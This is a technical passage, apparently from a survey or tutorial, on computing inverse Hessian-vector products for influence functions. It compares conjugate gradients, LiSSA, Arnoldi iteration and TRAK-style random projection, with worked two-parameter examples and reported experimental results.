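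The Gauss-Newton Hessian allows a similar shortcut. It is an average of terms $U_i^\top C_iU_i$, so we can multiply $d$ by the three factors in turn, from right to left. $U_id$ is the rate at which the model's outputs change along $d$, $C_i$ is a small matrix that depends only on the predicted probabilities, and multiplying by $U_i^\top$ is ordinary backpropagation. *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) estimates $U_id$ by running the model at $\theta+0.01d$ and $\theta-0.01d$ and dividing the difference in outputs by 0.02. The whole product then takes three forward passes and one backward pass. The paper's code can run LiSSA on language models with 7 billion parameters on one machine with four A100 GPUs.

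Even an exact product can give misleading influence estimates if the loss has uninformative second derivatives. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine, whose hinge loss $\max(0,1-s)$ consists of two straight pieces. Its second derivative is zero on both pieces and undefined where they meet, so it does not show how close an example is to the corner. When they set the second derivative to zero at the corner, influence functions considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. They then kept the trained weights but calculated influence using a smooth approximation to the hinge loss. For the 100 most influential examples, these predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

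### Finding the inverse by minimizing a quadratic

Let $A$ be the damped curvature matrix, either $H+\lambda I$ or $G+\lambda I$, and let $b$ be the query gradient. The IHVP is the vector $v$ that solves $Av=b$. If all the eigenvalues of $A$ are positive, the same vector minimizes

$$Q(v)=\tfrac12 v^\top Av-b^\top v,$$

because the gradient of $Q$ is $Av-b$, which is zero only at $v^\star=A^{-1}b$. A solver can therefore start anywhere and move downhill, and each step needs only a product of $A$ with a vector.

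If $A$ has a negative eigenvalue, $Q$ has no minimum and the solver can diverge. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, had this problem with two small language models and increased the damping until $Q$ stayed bounded along the solver's path. Using $G+\lambda I$ avoids the problem for the usual losses.

Pearlmutter also mentions the option of minimizing $\lVert Av-b\rVert^2$. This has a minimum for any $A$, but it squares the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. When $\kappa$ is large, the quadratic is a long, narrow valley, and progress along its floor is slow. The two-parameter example with damping 0.1 has eigenvalues 10.1 and 0.2, so $\kappa=50.5$ and $\kappa^2\approx 2{,}550$.

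### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method starts from $v_0=0$ and keeps track of the residual $r_t=b-Av_t$, which is the downhill direction of $Q$. The first search direction is $d_0=r_0=b$. Each step then computes

$$\alpha_t=\frac{r_t^\top r_t}{d_t^\top Ad_t},\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\alpha_td_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-\alpha_tAd_t,$$

$$\beta_t=\frac{r_{t+1}^\top r_{t+1}}{r_t^\top r_t},\qquad d_{t+1}=r_{t+1}+\beta_td_t.$$

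The step length $\alpha_t$ takes $v$ to the lowest point along $d_t$. Plain gradient descent would next follow the residual, and in a narrow valley it would zigzag. The $\beta_t$ term adjusts the new direction so that $d_{t+1}^\top Ad_t=0$. Such directions are called conjugate, and a step along one doesn't undo the progress made along another. Each step takes only one product with $A$, because $Ad_t$ can be computed once and used in both formulas where it appears.

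After $t$ steps, $v_t$ is the best possible combination of $b, Ab,\dots,A^{t-1}b$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a$, the starting error has been multiplied by $P(a)$, where $P$ is a polynomial of degree $t$ with $P(0)=1$. The method in effect chooses the polynomial that makes the total error smallest. If $A$ has only $m$ distinct eigenvalues, a polynomial of degree $m$ can be zero at all of them, so the method finishes in at most $m$ steps. For the general case, Fisher and colleagues give the standard bound

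$$\lVert v_t-v^\star\rVert_A^2\le 4\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}\right)^{2t}\lVert v_0-v^\star\rVert_A^2,\qquad \lVert x\rVert_A^2=x^\top Ax.$$

The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy therefore grows with $\sqrt\kappa$. In a large network, many directions have almost no curvature, so the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is about $\lambda$. Making the damping $\lambda$ 100 times smaller can then require about 10 times as many steps.

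The two-parameter example has two distinct eigenvalues, so conjugate gradients takes two steps to solve it. With $b=(1,1)$, the first step length is $2/10.3\approx0.194$, which gives $v_1=(0.194,0.194)$. For a training gradient of $(1,1)$, the score then has magnitude 0.39, far below the correct 5.10. The next direction is about $(-0.037,1.885)$, almost entirely along the flat axis, and a step of length 2.55 reaches the exact answer, $(0.099,5.000)$.

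Each of these steps needs the full curvature matrix, so it takes a pass over all the training examples. Using a new random minibatch at every step would take much less compute, but the formulas for $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are valid only if $A$ stays the same. If it changes, the directions are no longer conjugate and $r_t$ is no longer the residual of any single system.

The long steps make the error worse. If the second step of the example uses a minibatch whose undamped curvature along the flat axis is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the flat component of the answer is 2.6 instead of 5. If the minibatch has no curvature along that axis, the component is 9.6. One way to avoid this is to use a single subset of the data for every step. The method then converges, but to the solution for the subset's curvature matrix.

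### LiSSA as a series for the inverse

LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) can use a new minibatch at each step. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016) developed it in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* to train convex models such as logistic regression.

It is based on the geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, because $1-a$ is between −1 and 1 and its powers shrink to zero. The matrix version, called the Neumann series, is

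$$A^{-1}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-A)^k,$$

and it converges when every eigenvalue of $A$ is between 0 and 2. Curvature matrices usually have much larger eigenvalues, so the calculation first multiplies $A$ by a small positive number $\eta$. Since $A^{-1}=\eta(\eta A)^{-1}$, the IHVP becomes

$$A^{-1}b=\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta A)^kb.$$

There is no need to compute the powers separately. Starting from $v_0=0$, the recursion

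$$v_t=\eta b+(I-\eta A)v_{t-1}$$

adds one more term of the series at each step. LiSSA replaces $A$ with an estimate $\tilde A_t$ from a new random example or minibatch:

$$v_t=\eta b+(I-\eta\tilde A_t)v_{t-1}.$$

The new sample is independent of $v_{t-1}$, so the expected value of $v_t$ follows the noise-free recursion exactly. The average of many runs therefore approaches the truncated series, and the only bias comes from the truncation.

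The factor $\eta$ on $b$ is easy to omit. Klochkov and Liu leave it out when they first write the recursion, although the form they analyze includes it. Without it, the result converges to $A^{-1}b/\eta$. With $\eta=1/10.1$ in the two-parameter example, the score's magnitude would be 51.5 instead of 5.1. Multiplying the final vector by $\eta$ corrects the error.

With the same $\eta$ and no sampling noise, LiSSA solves the steep direction in one step, since $1-10.1/10.1=0$. In the flat direction, each step multiplies the error by $1-0.2/10.1\approx0.980$, so it takes about 230 steps to reduce the error to 1%:

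| Steps | Steep direction | Flat direction | Magnitude of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.906 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 3.161 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 4.323 | 4.42 |
| 230 | 0.099 | 4.950 | 5.05 |
| Exact | 0.099 | 5.000 | 5.10 |

Stopping LiSSA early has much the same effect as increasing the damping. After 10 steps, the magnitude is 1.01, almost the same as the exact answer with damping 1 instead of 0.1. An unfinished run can therefore look stable while giving flat directions much less weight than the chosen damping implies.

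Agarwal and colleagues prove that a depth of about $2\kappa\ln(4\kappa)$ steps is enough for their optimizer, so the depth grows with $\kappa$ instead of $\sqrt\kappa$. Their bound also requires averaging a number of independent runs that grows with the square of a condition number defined as the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of individual examples. Using this ratio makes the bound very conservative. In their experiments, a small constant number of runs, often just one, was enough.

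### LiSSA as stochastic gradient descent

The gradient of $Q$ is $Av-b$. One step of stochastic gradient descent on $Q$, with step size $\eta$ and a minibatch estimate of $A$, is

$$v_t=v_{t-1}-\eta(\tilde A_tv_{t-1}-b).$$

Rearranging the terms gives the LiSSA recursion. Fisher and colleagues prove that the two algorithms produce identical sequences if they start from the same vector and draw the same examples. Agarwal and colleagues had already described LiSSA as "partial" stochastic gradient descent because it samples $A$ but uses the exact $b$.

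LiSSA tolerates minibatches better than conjugate gradients does because its step size is fixed and small, so no single batch has much effect. The minibatch that halved the flat component in the conjugate gradient example would move a nearly converged LiSSA estimate only from 5 to about 4.9. Over many steps, errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

The equivalence also lets Fisher and colleagues apply known results about stochastic gradient descent. With step size $1/(2L)$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of any single example, the expected squared error after $t$ steps is at most a constant times

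$$\kappa\Delta\exp\!\left(-\frac{t}{4\kappa}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{t}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the squared size of the exact solution, $\sigma^2$ measures the sampling noise, and $\kappa$ is now $L$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. Both the error and $\Delta$ use the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_A$. The exponential term measures how much of the starting error remains, and the other term measures the effect of sampling noise. The bound applies to the average of the later iterates, but LiSSA usually returns the last iterate, which keeps fluctuating around the solution unless the step size shrinks.

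From bounds like this one, Fisher and colleagues estimated how many single-example Hessian-vector products each solver needs to bring the squared error down to $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants:

| Solver | Products needed |
|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | $N\sqrt{\kappa}\,\log(\Delta/\varepsilon)$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent | $\sigma^2/\varepsilon+\kappa\log(\kappa\Delta/\varepsilon)$ |
| SVRG | $(N+\kappa)\log(\kappa\Delta/\varepsilon)$ |
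| Accelerated SVRG | $(N+\sqrt{N\kappa})\log(\kappa\Delta/\varepsilon)$ |

SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient) is a form of stochastic gradient descent that periodically computes a full-data product and uses it to cancel much of the noise. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs an amount of compute that doesn't depend on $N$, so it can give a rough answer without a full pass over the data. But high accuracy takes much more compute, because the noise term grows 100-fold when $\varepsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller. For conjugate gradients and SVRG, compute grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$.

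Fisher and colleagues argue that very accurate solves often have little value because the training set is a random sample, so even an exact IHVP differs from the one an unlimited dataset would give. In their analysis, the squared difference shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the dataset must grow like $1/\varepsilon$ to reach a total squared error of $\varepsilon$. At that size, SVRG loses most of its advantage over plain stochastic gradient descent. The argument applies when the aim is to learn about the underlying population, but solver error still matters in full when explaining one particular trained model.

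The theory covers convex losses, but Fisher and colleagues also ran the solvers on two small language models, BART-base for question answering and DistilGPT-2 for continuing text. They compared the results with a long SVRG run on their largest training sets, of 5,000 and 2,000 examples. Stochastic gradient descent and SVRG had similar errors, and conjugate gradients matched them when given a large computing budget. But for text continuation, the error varied widely and hardly depended on the number of training examples. Fisher and colleagues suggest that no single example has much influence on such an open-ended task.

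### Koh and Liang's settings

The original version of LiSSA relied on the simple form of a single example's Hessian in models such as logistic regression. Koh and Liang adapted LiSSA for influence functions and used Pearlmutter's method to compute the Hessian-vector products, which extended it to any model that software can differentiate twice.

They sampled one training example at each step, ran the recursion for $t$ steps, and averaged $r$ independent runs. They assumed that no example's Hessian had an eigenvalue above 1, and scaled the loss down when this didn't hold. When they had no bound on the eigenvalues, they tuned the scale until the series converged. For non-convex losses, they suggested sampling a minibatch instead of a single example to make the recursion more stable.

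On their MNIST logistic regression, 10 LiSSA runs of 5,000 steps each gave predictions that closely matched leave-one-out retraining, as conjugate gradients had. The 10 runs used 50,000 single-example Hessian-vector products in total, fewer than one conjugate gradient step over all 55,000 training examples. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

This case was favorable because the loss was convex and a penalty on large weights kept the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue away from zero. Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients for their convolutional network, so the correlation of 0.86 they found there is not evidence about LiSSA. Later critics reported that LiSSA did not converge reliably on deep networks and that finding good settings for it took a lot of computation.

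### Choosing the step size, batch size and number of steps

Klochkov and Liu showed that two properties of the Gauss-Newton Hessian can replace that search. One is its largest eigenvalue, $\mu_{\max}$. The other is its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Their rules are

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\mu_{\max}+\lambda},\qquad \text{batch size}\ge\frac{C\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{\mu_{\max}},\qquad \text{steps}\approx\frac{2}{\eta\lambda},$$

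where $C$ is a constant they set to 2. The damping $\lambda$ is still the user's choice, and they used 5 in their examples.

The step size is small enough for the steepest direction, as in the two-parameter example. The number of steps needed depends on the flattest directions, where each step multiplies the error by about $1-\eta\lambda$. After $2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, a direction with no curvature still has about 14% of its starting error, and reducing that to 1% takes a little over twice as many steps.

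The batch-size rule is needed because a step size that is safe for the average curvature can be far too large for a single example. Suppose each training example has a curvature of 1,000 along just one of 100 perpendicular directions, and each direction has the same number of examples. The average curvature is then 10 along every direction. With damping 0.1, the recommended step size is $1/10.1$.

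When each batch contains a single example, 99% of steps use an example with no curvature along a given one of these directions, and the error in that direction shrinks by 1%. The other 1% of steps multiply the error by $1-1000.1/10.1\approx-98$. The average multiplier is zero, so the expected estimate is correct after one step. But the average squared multiplier is about 97, so individual runs diverge. With $B$ examples in each batch, the average squared multiplier falls to about $97/B$, and the average squared error stops growing once $B$ is above 97. The trace in this example is 1,000 and $\mu_{\max}$ is 10, so the rule gives a batch size of at least 200, about twice what is needed.

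Klochkov and Liu construct a binary classification task and prove that the expected LiSSA estimate can converge to the right answer while the expected squared error grows without limit. Averaging several diverging runs does not help, because the average also has unbounded variance. Even when the batch is large enough to prevent divergence, some sampling error remains after any number of steps, though larger batches reduce it.

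The batch rule relies on an assumption about how much the curvature varies between batches. Klochkov and Liu justify it by assuming a particular distribution of gradients and, for language models, little correlation between the gradients of different tokens in a sequence. They also measured the variation for two image classifiers and one language model, and found that it fell as batch size increased, as expected.

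To estimate the trace, they multiplied $G$ by random vectors and took the dot product of each result with the original vector. For the largest eigenvalue, they compressed $G$ into a much smaller matrix using random projections and computed the eigenvalues of that. With a damping of 5, the estimates led to these settings:

| Model | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
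| ResNet-18 | 15,000 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 470 | 0.002 | 90 images | 200 |
| OPT 1.3B | 12,000 | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 7B | 40,000 | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 570,000 | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The traces here are approximate totals calculated from the paper's per-parameter averages. The paper gives a minimum batch size of 5 for ResNet-50, but its formula gives about 90, which is shown here. For language models, batch size is measured in tokens, so a single sequence of ordinary length is enough.

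These step counts are manageable mainly because the damping is large. With a damping of 0.05, the same formula gives more than 200,000 steps for Mistral 7B. Klochkov and Liu therefore conclude that LiSSA can be feasible on large models if the damping is large enough.

Klochkov and Liu tested the settings on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by comparing LiSSA scores with the PBRF of Bae and colleagues, using 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. For some training images, the two sets of scores agreed closely. For others, both were almost indistinguishable from zero. In a third group, both were large but disagreed, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to the PBRF moving the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

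They also varied the batch size on ResNet-18. Batches of 100 and 200 converged faster than batches of 10, even though they averaged the results for the small batches over 10 runs. The small batches did not cause divergence here, so the evidence for divergence comes from the constructed example.

Klochkov and Liu also tested what the inverse adds to a plain dot product of gradients. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and measured the similarity of every pair using OPT 1.3B. Applying the inverse mostly lowered the similarity of unrelated sentences, so the paraphrases stood out more. They suggest that high-curvature directions, which the inverse gives less weight, represent common features such as sentence structure. The test is small. Its stated step size of 0.003 is three times the value they recommend for this model and slightly above the limit for convergence implied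 by their estimate of the largest eigenvalue, so either the step size or the estimate may be inaccurate.

### Why every query needs a new solve

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA both return $A^{-1}b$ for one particular $b$, so each new query gradient requires a new run. The step size and batch size can be reused because they depend only on the curvature matrix, but the matrix-vector products must be recomputed. Several queries can share minibatches and some of the forward computation, but each still needs its own directional derivative and backward pass at every step.

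At the recommended settings for Llama-1 7B, each query takes 1,000 Gauss-Newton products, so 100 queries take 100,000. Solving for training gradients instead would help only if there were fewer training examples than queries, as in the ImageNet test.

Some later methods reduce the number of steps. ASTRA does this by using EK-FAC to even out the curvature before running a similar iteration. Others do most of the computation once and reuse the results. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC gave scores about as accurate as LiSSA's with far less computation per query, and DataInf replaces the iteration with a closed formula suited to LoRA adapters. A method can also use Hessian-vector products to find the main eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, then store them and reuse them for many queries.

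## Low-rank approximations with Arnoldi iteration and random projections

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) used Arnoldi iteration to find some of the Hessian's eigenvectors once and store them, which avoids a new solve for every query. They could then reduce each gradient to a short list of its components along those eigenvectors and compute an influence score as a short dot product.

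The Arnoldi method keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, even though these get the least weight in the inverse Hessian. The resulting error depends on the damping, how fast the eigenvalues fall off, and the gradients. Random projection also reduces the dimension of the gradients, but it does not favor any direction.

### Finding the leading eigenvectors

When a vector is repeatedly multiplied by $H$, its components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues soon dominate. The vectors $v, Hv, H^2v,\dots$ therefore span a subspace, known as a Krylov subspace, that soon contains good approximations to the leading eigenvectors. The vectors themselves become almost parallel, so Arnoldi iteration makes each new one perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

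1. Draw a random vector $v$ and set $w_1=v/\lVert v\rVert$.
2. Compute $u=Hw_i$ with one Hessian-vector product.
3. For each $j\le i$, record $A_{ji}=w_j^\top u$ and subtract $A_{ji}w_j$ from $u$.
4. Record $A_{i+1,i}=\lVert u\rVert$, set $w_{i+1}=u/\lVert u\rVert$, and return to step 2 until $n$ products are done.
5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the small $n\times n$ matrix $A$, and keep the $k$ eigenvalues $\mu_j$ with the largest magnitude.
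6. Use the entries of each small eigenvector as weights to combine the $w_i$ into a full-length vector $e_j$, an approximate eigenvector of $H$.

The influence score is then

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{(e_j^\top g_q)(e_j^\top g_m)}{\mu_j}.$$

Dividing by $k$ eigenvalues has replaced the matrix inversion, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) points out.

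In the two-parameter example, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, suppose the starting vector is $w_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Its product with $H$ has a component of 5.05 along $w_1$. The remainder has length 4.95 and gives $w_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The small matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1. Two steps recover the whole Hessian here because there are only two parameters. In a large network, $n$ is far smaller than $p$, and the method finds only the largest eigenvalues.

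Conjugate gradients also searches a Krylov subspace, but builds it from the query gradient, so the subspace is specific to that query. Arnoldi iteration starts from a random vector, so its subspace can be reused across queries but may miss directions that matter for a particular one.

Each component $e_j^\top g$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters move along $e_j$. Software can compute it alongside the forward pass, without a backward pass. This uses less memory than storing full gradients and allows larger batches.

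### Memory, computing time and Lanczos iteration

The one-time Arnoldi run takes $n$ Hessian-vector products and stores $n$ vectors, each with one entry per model parameter. Schioppa and colleagues used $n=200$. At four bytes per number, 200 vectors for a model with 300 million parameters take 240 gigabytes. For their vision transformers, they moved the vectors from the accelerator to host memory. Keeping ten eigenvectors afterwards takes 12 gigabytes, and each training example needs only ten numbers.

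Lanczos iteration is the version of Arnoldi iteration for symmetric matrices. When $H$ is symmetric, the new vector $Hw_i$ is perpendicular to every earlier vector except $w_i$ and $w_{i-1}$, so Lanczos subtracts only those two components. It needs fewer dot products than Arnoldi, and it doesn't have to store the older vectors if the goal is only to find eigenvalues.

With this shortcut, rounding errors gradually stop the vectors from being perpendicular, and Lanczos can then return several copies of the same eigenvalue. Arnoldi prevents this by subtracting the components along all the earlier vectors, so it must store them. Schioppa and colleagues also estimated $H$ from small batches of data, and if the batch changes between steps, the products no longer come from one symmetric matrix.

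### Results on models with up to 300 million parameters

Schioppa and colleagues tested the method mainly on finding mislabeled examples. They ranked examples by self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. A wrong label tends to produce high self-influence because the other examples don't support it. This task is the worst case for LiSSA because self-influence needs a separate IHVP for every training example.

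For their main comparison, they trained a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, with random labels on 20% of the training images. The comparison included TracIn, which sums plain gradient dot products over saved training checkpoints, and random projection without curvature. Average precision is 100 when every mislabeled example ranks above all the others.

| Method | Scoring time (seconds) | Average precision |
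|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 | 95.0 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint | 5 | 94.0 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | 42 | 98.7 |
| Random projection, 10 dimensions | 0.2 | 87.7 |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| Arnoldi, 10 eigenvectors | 0.2 | 84.0 |
| Arnoldi, 100 eigenvectors | 1.9 | 92.9 |

Schioppa and colleagues report that Arnoldi iteration was three to four orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, excluding the 353 seconds needed to find the eigenvectors. With that time included, it was about 14 times faster, and the advantage would grow with the number of examples to score.

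The accuracy figures are weak evidence of the quality of the inverse. With one checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, which doesn't involve the Hessian, yet it came within one point of LiSSA. Using full-data Hessian-vector products hardly changed Arnoldi's results, so batch noise doesn't explain why Arnoldi did worse than random projection.

Curvature helped more in machine translation. Schioppa and colleagues trained a Transformer on 6 million German–English sentence pairs, then took samples of 4,096 pairs and shuffled the translations of 256 pairs in each. Arnoldi iteration took 139 minutes. With 10 eigenvectors, it reached an average precision of 47.8, compared with 31.3 for random projections of the same size. With 20, it reached 54.4, compared with 28.0. Using only the last three decoder layers reduced the 10-eigenvector Arnoldi score from 47.8 to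 28.1.

They then scored 100 million noisy sentence pairs from the web, at 2.2 million an hour, and trained new models on the pairs with the lowest self-influence. Training on the 10% ranked cleanest by Arnoldi iteration gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 30.8. The score was 28.6 when random projections were used to select the pairs, and 17.8 with the full dataset. Keeping only 1% of the pairs lowered the Arnoldi result to 19.6, possibly because those sentences were too simple for the model to learn much from.

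The largest model was a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, and 200 iterations on it took 15 hours on a four-core TPU. Training had ended at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions, so Schioppa and colleagues used only the positive eigenvalues. With all parameters and 10 dimensions, Arnoldi found mislabeled CIFAR-10 images with an average precision of 57.0, compared with 59.0 for random projection. With only the top tenth of the parameters, Arnoldi scored 64.4 and random projection 62.3. These results show that the method can run at this size, but they don't show a consistent benefit from using curvature.

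### Whether the largest eigenvalues are enough

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so Arnoldi keeps the directions that affect the formula least. In the two-parameter example with damping 0.1 and both gradients equal to $(1,1)$, keeping only the leading eigenvector loses 98% of the score.

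Schioppa and colleagues defend the choice with a bound on the quadratic that the influence formula minimizes. Dropping all but the top $k$ eigenvalues changes the quadratic by at most $\frac12|\mu_{k+1}|\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ now stands for the shift in the parameters. This bound can be large even when $\mu_{k+1}$ is small, because the shift grows in flat directions. In the example without damping, the best shift is 0.1 along the steep axis and 10 along the flat one. The curvature terms are $\frac12\times10\times0.1^2=0.05$ and $\frac12\times0.1\times10^2=5$, so the bound allows a large error from dropping the flat direction.

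Schioppa and colleagues also argue that flat directions may add more noise than information. If the error in the estimated Hessian is equally large in every direction, the variance of the computed IHVP along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ is proportional to $1/\mu^2$. On a network with about 3,000 parameters, Arnoldi with enough eigenvectors was better than the exact Hessian at finding mislabeled images, which they attribute to the exact Hessian's near-zero eigenvalues. But the assumption of equal error is doubtful for the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Every example contributes nonnegative curvature to it, so a direction with little average curvature has little curvature in most examples.

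Truncation with Arnoldi helps with instability by leaving out the many eigenvalues near zero. But large negative eigenvalues may remain. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports a ResNet whose most negative eigenvalue was about −5, far too large in magnitude for the usual damping of around $10^{-4}$ to offset. Truncation may keep such an eigenvalue because it may be among the largest in magnitude, so the method also needs a rule for negative eigenvalues.

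Experiments that compare directions mostly support the objection. Schioppa and colleagues applied Arnoldi iteration to the inverse Hessian, which favors the flattest directions. On the larger MNIST network, 10 of these directions gave an average precision of 91.9, compared with 84.0 for the 10 steepest, but the advantage disappeared with 100 directions. Each iteration also required a separate 50-step LiSSA run, so they did not consider the approach competitive.

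*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests this more directly on MNIST and FashionMNIST by grouping eigenvectors by eigenvalue and measuring the LDS after projecting the calculation onto different groups. Restricting the calculation to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS, and the LDS rose substantially as the iterative solver made progress in low-curvature directions. The damping was only $10^{-4}$, chosen to make the effect of low-curvature directions visible, so the drop in LDS would probably be smaller with heavier damping.

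Arnoldi has also done poorly in broader comparisons. Park and colleagues found its scores "not very predictive" by the LDS. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.071 for Arnoldi and 0.612 for EK-FAC on a small GPT-NeoX language model. Arnoldi also took longer than EK-FAC to prepare (3.4 hours against 1.2) and to score (235 seconds against 3.6). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the missing directions, because the methods also differ in other ways.

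### How damping and spectral decay affect the loss

The gradient $(1,1)$ makes truncation look especially bad because it is as large along the flat axis as along the steep one. Typical gradients are smaller in flat directions. If the curvature matrix is the Fisher matrix, the mean square of gradients with sampled labels along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue $\mu$. The average contribution of that direction to an example's self-influence is therefore

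$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

In the two-parameter example with damping 0.1, this ratio is $10/10.1\approx0.99$ for the steep direction and $0.1/0.2=0.5$ for the flat one. Dropping the flat direction now loses 34% of the average instead of 98%. Heo and colleagues use the same ratio to justify keeping the top eigenvectors when they compress gradients.

The sum of these ratios over all directions is the effective dimension of the curvature matrix. Directions with eigenvalues far above $\lambda$ each add about 1, and those far below it each add about $\mu/\lambda$. Truncation is safe on average if the retained directions account for most of the sum. Small eigenvalues can still matter if there are enough of them, as two invented spectra show. One starts at 100 and halves with each eigenvalue. The other has ten eigenvalues of 100 and a million of 0.001. The table gives the share of average self-influence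 that the top ten directions hold:

| Damping | Eigenvalues that keep halving | Ten large and a million small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 48% |

More damping reduces the loss only up to a point, because the top directions' share of the score can't exceed their share of the eigenvalue sum. That share is 50% for the spectrum with a million small eigenvalues. This limit gives a rough check for real models. By Klochkov and Liu's estimates for Mistral 7B, the largest eigenvalue is about 1% of the sum, so ten directions hold at most about 10% of the average score, whatever the damping.

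These averages are for an example's influence on itself. Between unrelated examples, contributions vary in sign, so many small ones partly cancel. For the second spectrum with damping 0.1, the million flat directions account for about 91% of the variance in scores between unrelated examples, compared with 99.9% of average self-influence. A query gradient can also have an unusually large component in a flat direction, as $(1,1)$ does, and truncation then causes a much larger error than it does on average.

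Some of this loss is avoidable. Arnoldi gives every discarded direction a weight of zero, but the damped inverse gives it $1/(\mu+\lambda)$. Treating the discarded eigenvalues as zero gives those directions a weight of $1/\lambda$ instead:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac1\lambda I-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\mu_j}{\lambda(\mu_j+\lambda)}\,e_je_j^\top.$$

The weight on a discarded direction is then too large by a fraction $\mu/\lambda$. This error is only 1% for the million small eigenvalues at damping 0.1. In the two-parameter example it is 100%, because $\mu$ equals $\lambda$, and the score is 10.1 instead of 5.1. *LoRIF* uses this form of truncation on compressed gradients. The drawback of this truncation is that its first term requires the full dot product $g_q^\top g_m$, which can't be computed from $k$ components alone.

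### Random projection and TRAK

Random projection approximates that dot product without finding any eigenvectors. It multiplies every gradient by the same $k\times p$ matrix $P$ of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The dot product of two projected gradients then equals the original one on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert b\rVert^2+(a^\top b)^2}{k}}$$

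for Gaussian entries and gradients $a$ and $b$. This doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With $k=4{,}000$ and nearly perpendicular gradients, the error is about 1.6% of the product of their lengths. That is small for two similar gradients, but it can exceed the true dot product of two unrelated ones.

A dot product alone still lacks the inverse. TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, projects the gradients first and then builds a curvature matrix in the projected space, where it has only $k^2$ entries. For a classifier, let $c_i$ be the probability of the correct label on example $i$. The query is the log-odds $f=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, so the training gradient is $-(1-c_i)\nabla f(z_i)$. Write $\phi_i=P\nabla f(z_i)$ for the projected gradient of the log-odds, $\phi_q$ for that of the query, and $\Phi$ for the matrix with rows $\phi_i^\top$.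 The score from one model is

$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-c_i).$$

The two minus signs cancel, so a positive score again means more weight on the example raises the query value. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a sum over examples, not an average, so the score already includes the division by $N$. The Gauss-Newton Hessian would also weight each example by $c_i(1-c_i)$, but Park and colleagues left out these weights because they made little difference.

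TRAK then averages over several models trained on random halves of the data, and for tasks with many classes it sets small scores to zero. With 20 models, it reached an LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 in about 20 minutes, and with 10 models it reached 0.416 on QNLI. Influence functions with LiSSA scored 0.037 on CIFAR-10 and 0.114 on QNLI. Park and colleagues had to restrict LiSSA to the last layer because it diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers, so the gap reflects the choice of layers as well as the averaging over models and the curvature matrix.

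Increasing the projection dimension raised TRAK's LDS at first and then lowered it. Park and colleagues suggest that a small projection acts as regularization. This is plausible because the formula has no damping, so $k$ limits how many flat directions can enter the inverse. The best dimension grew with the number of models averaged.

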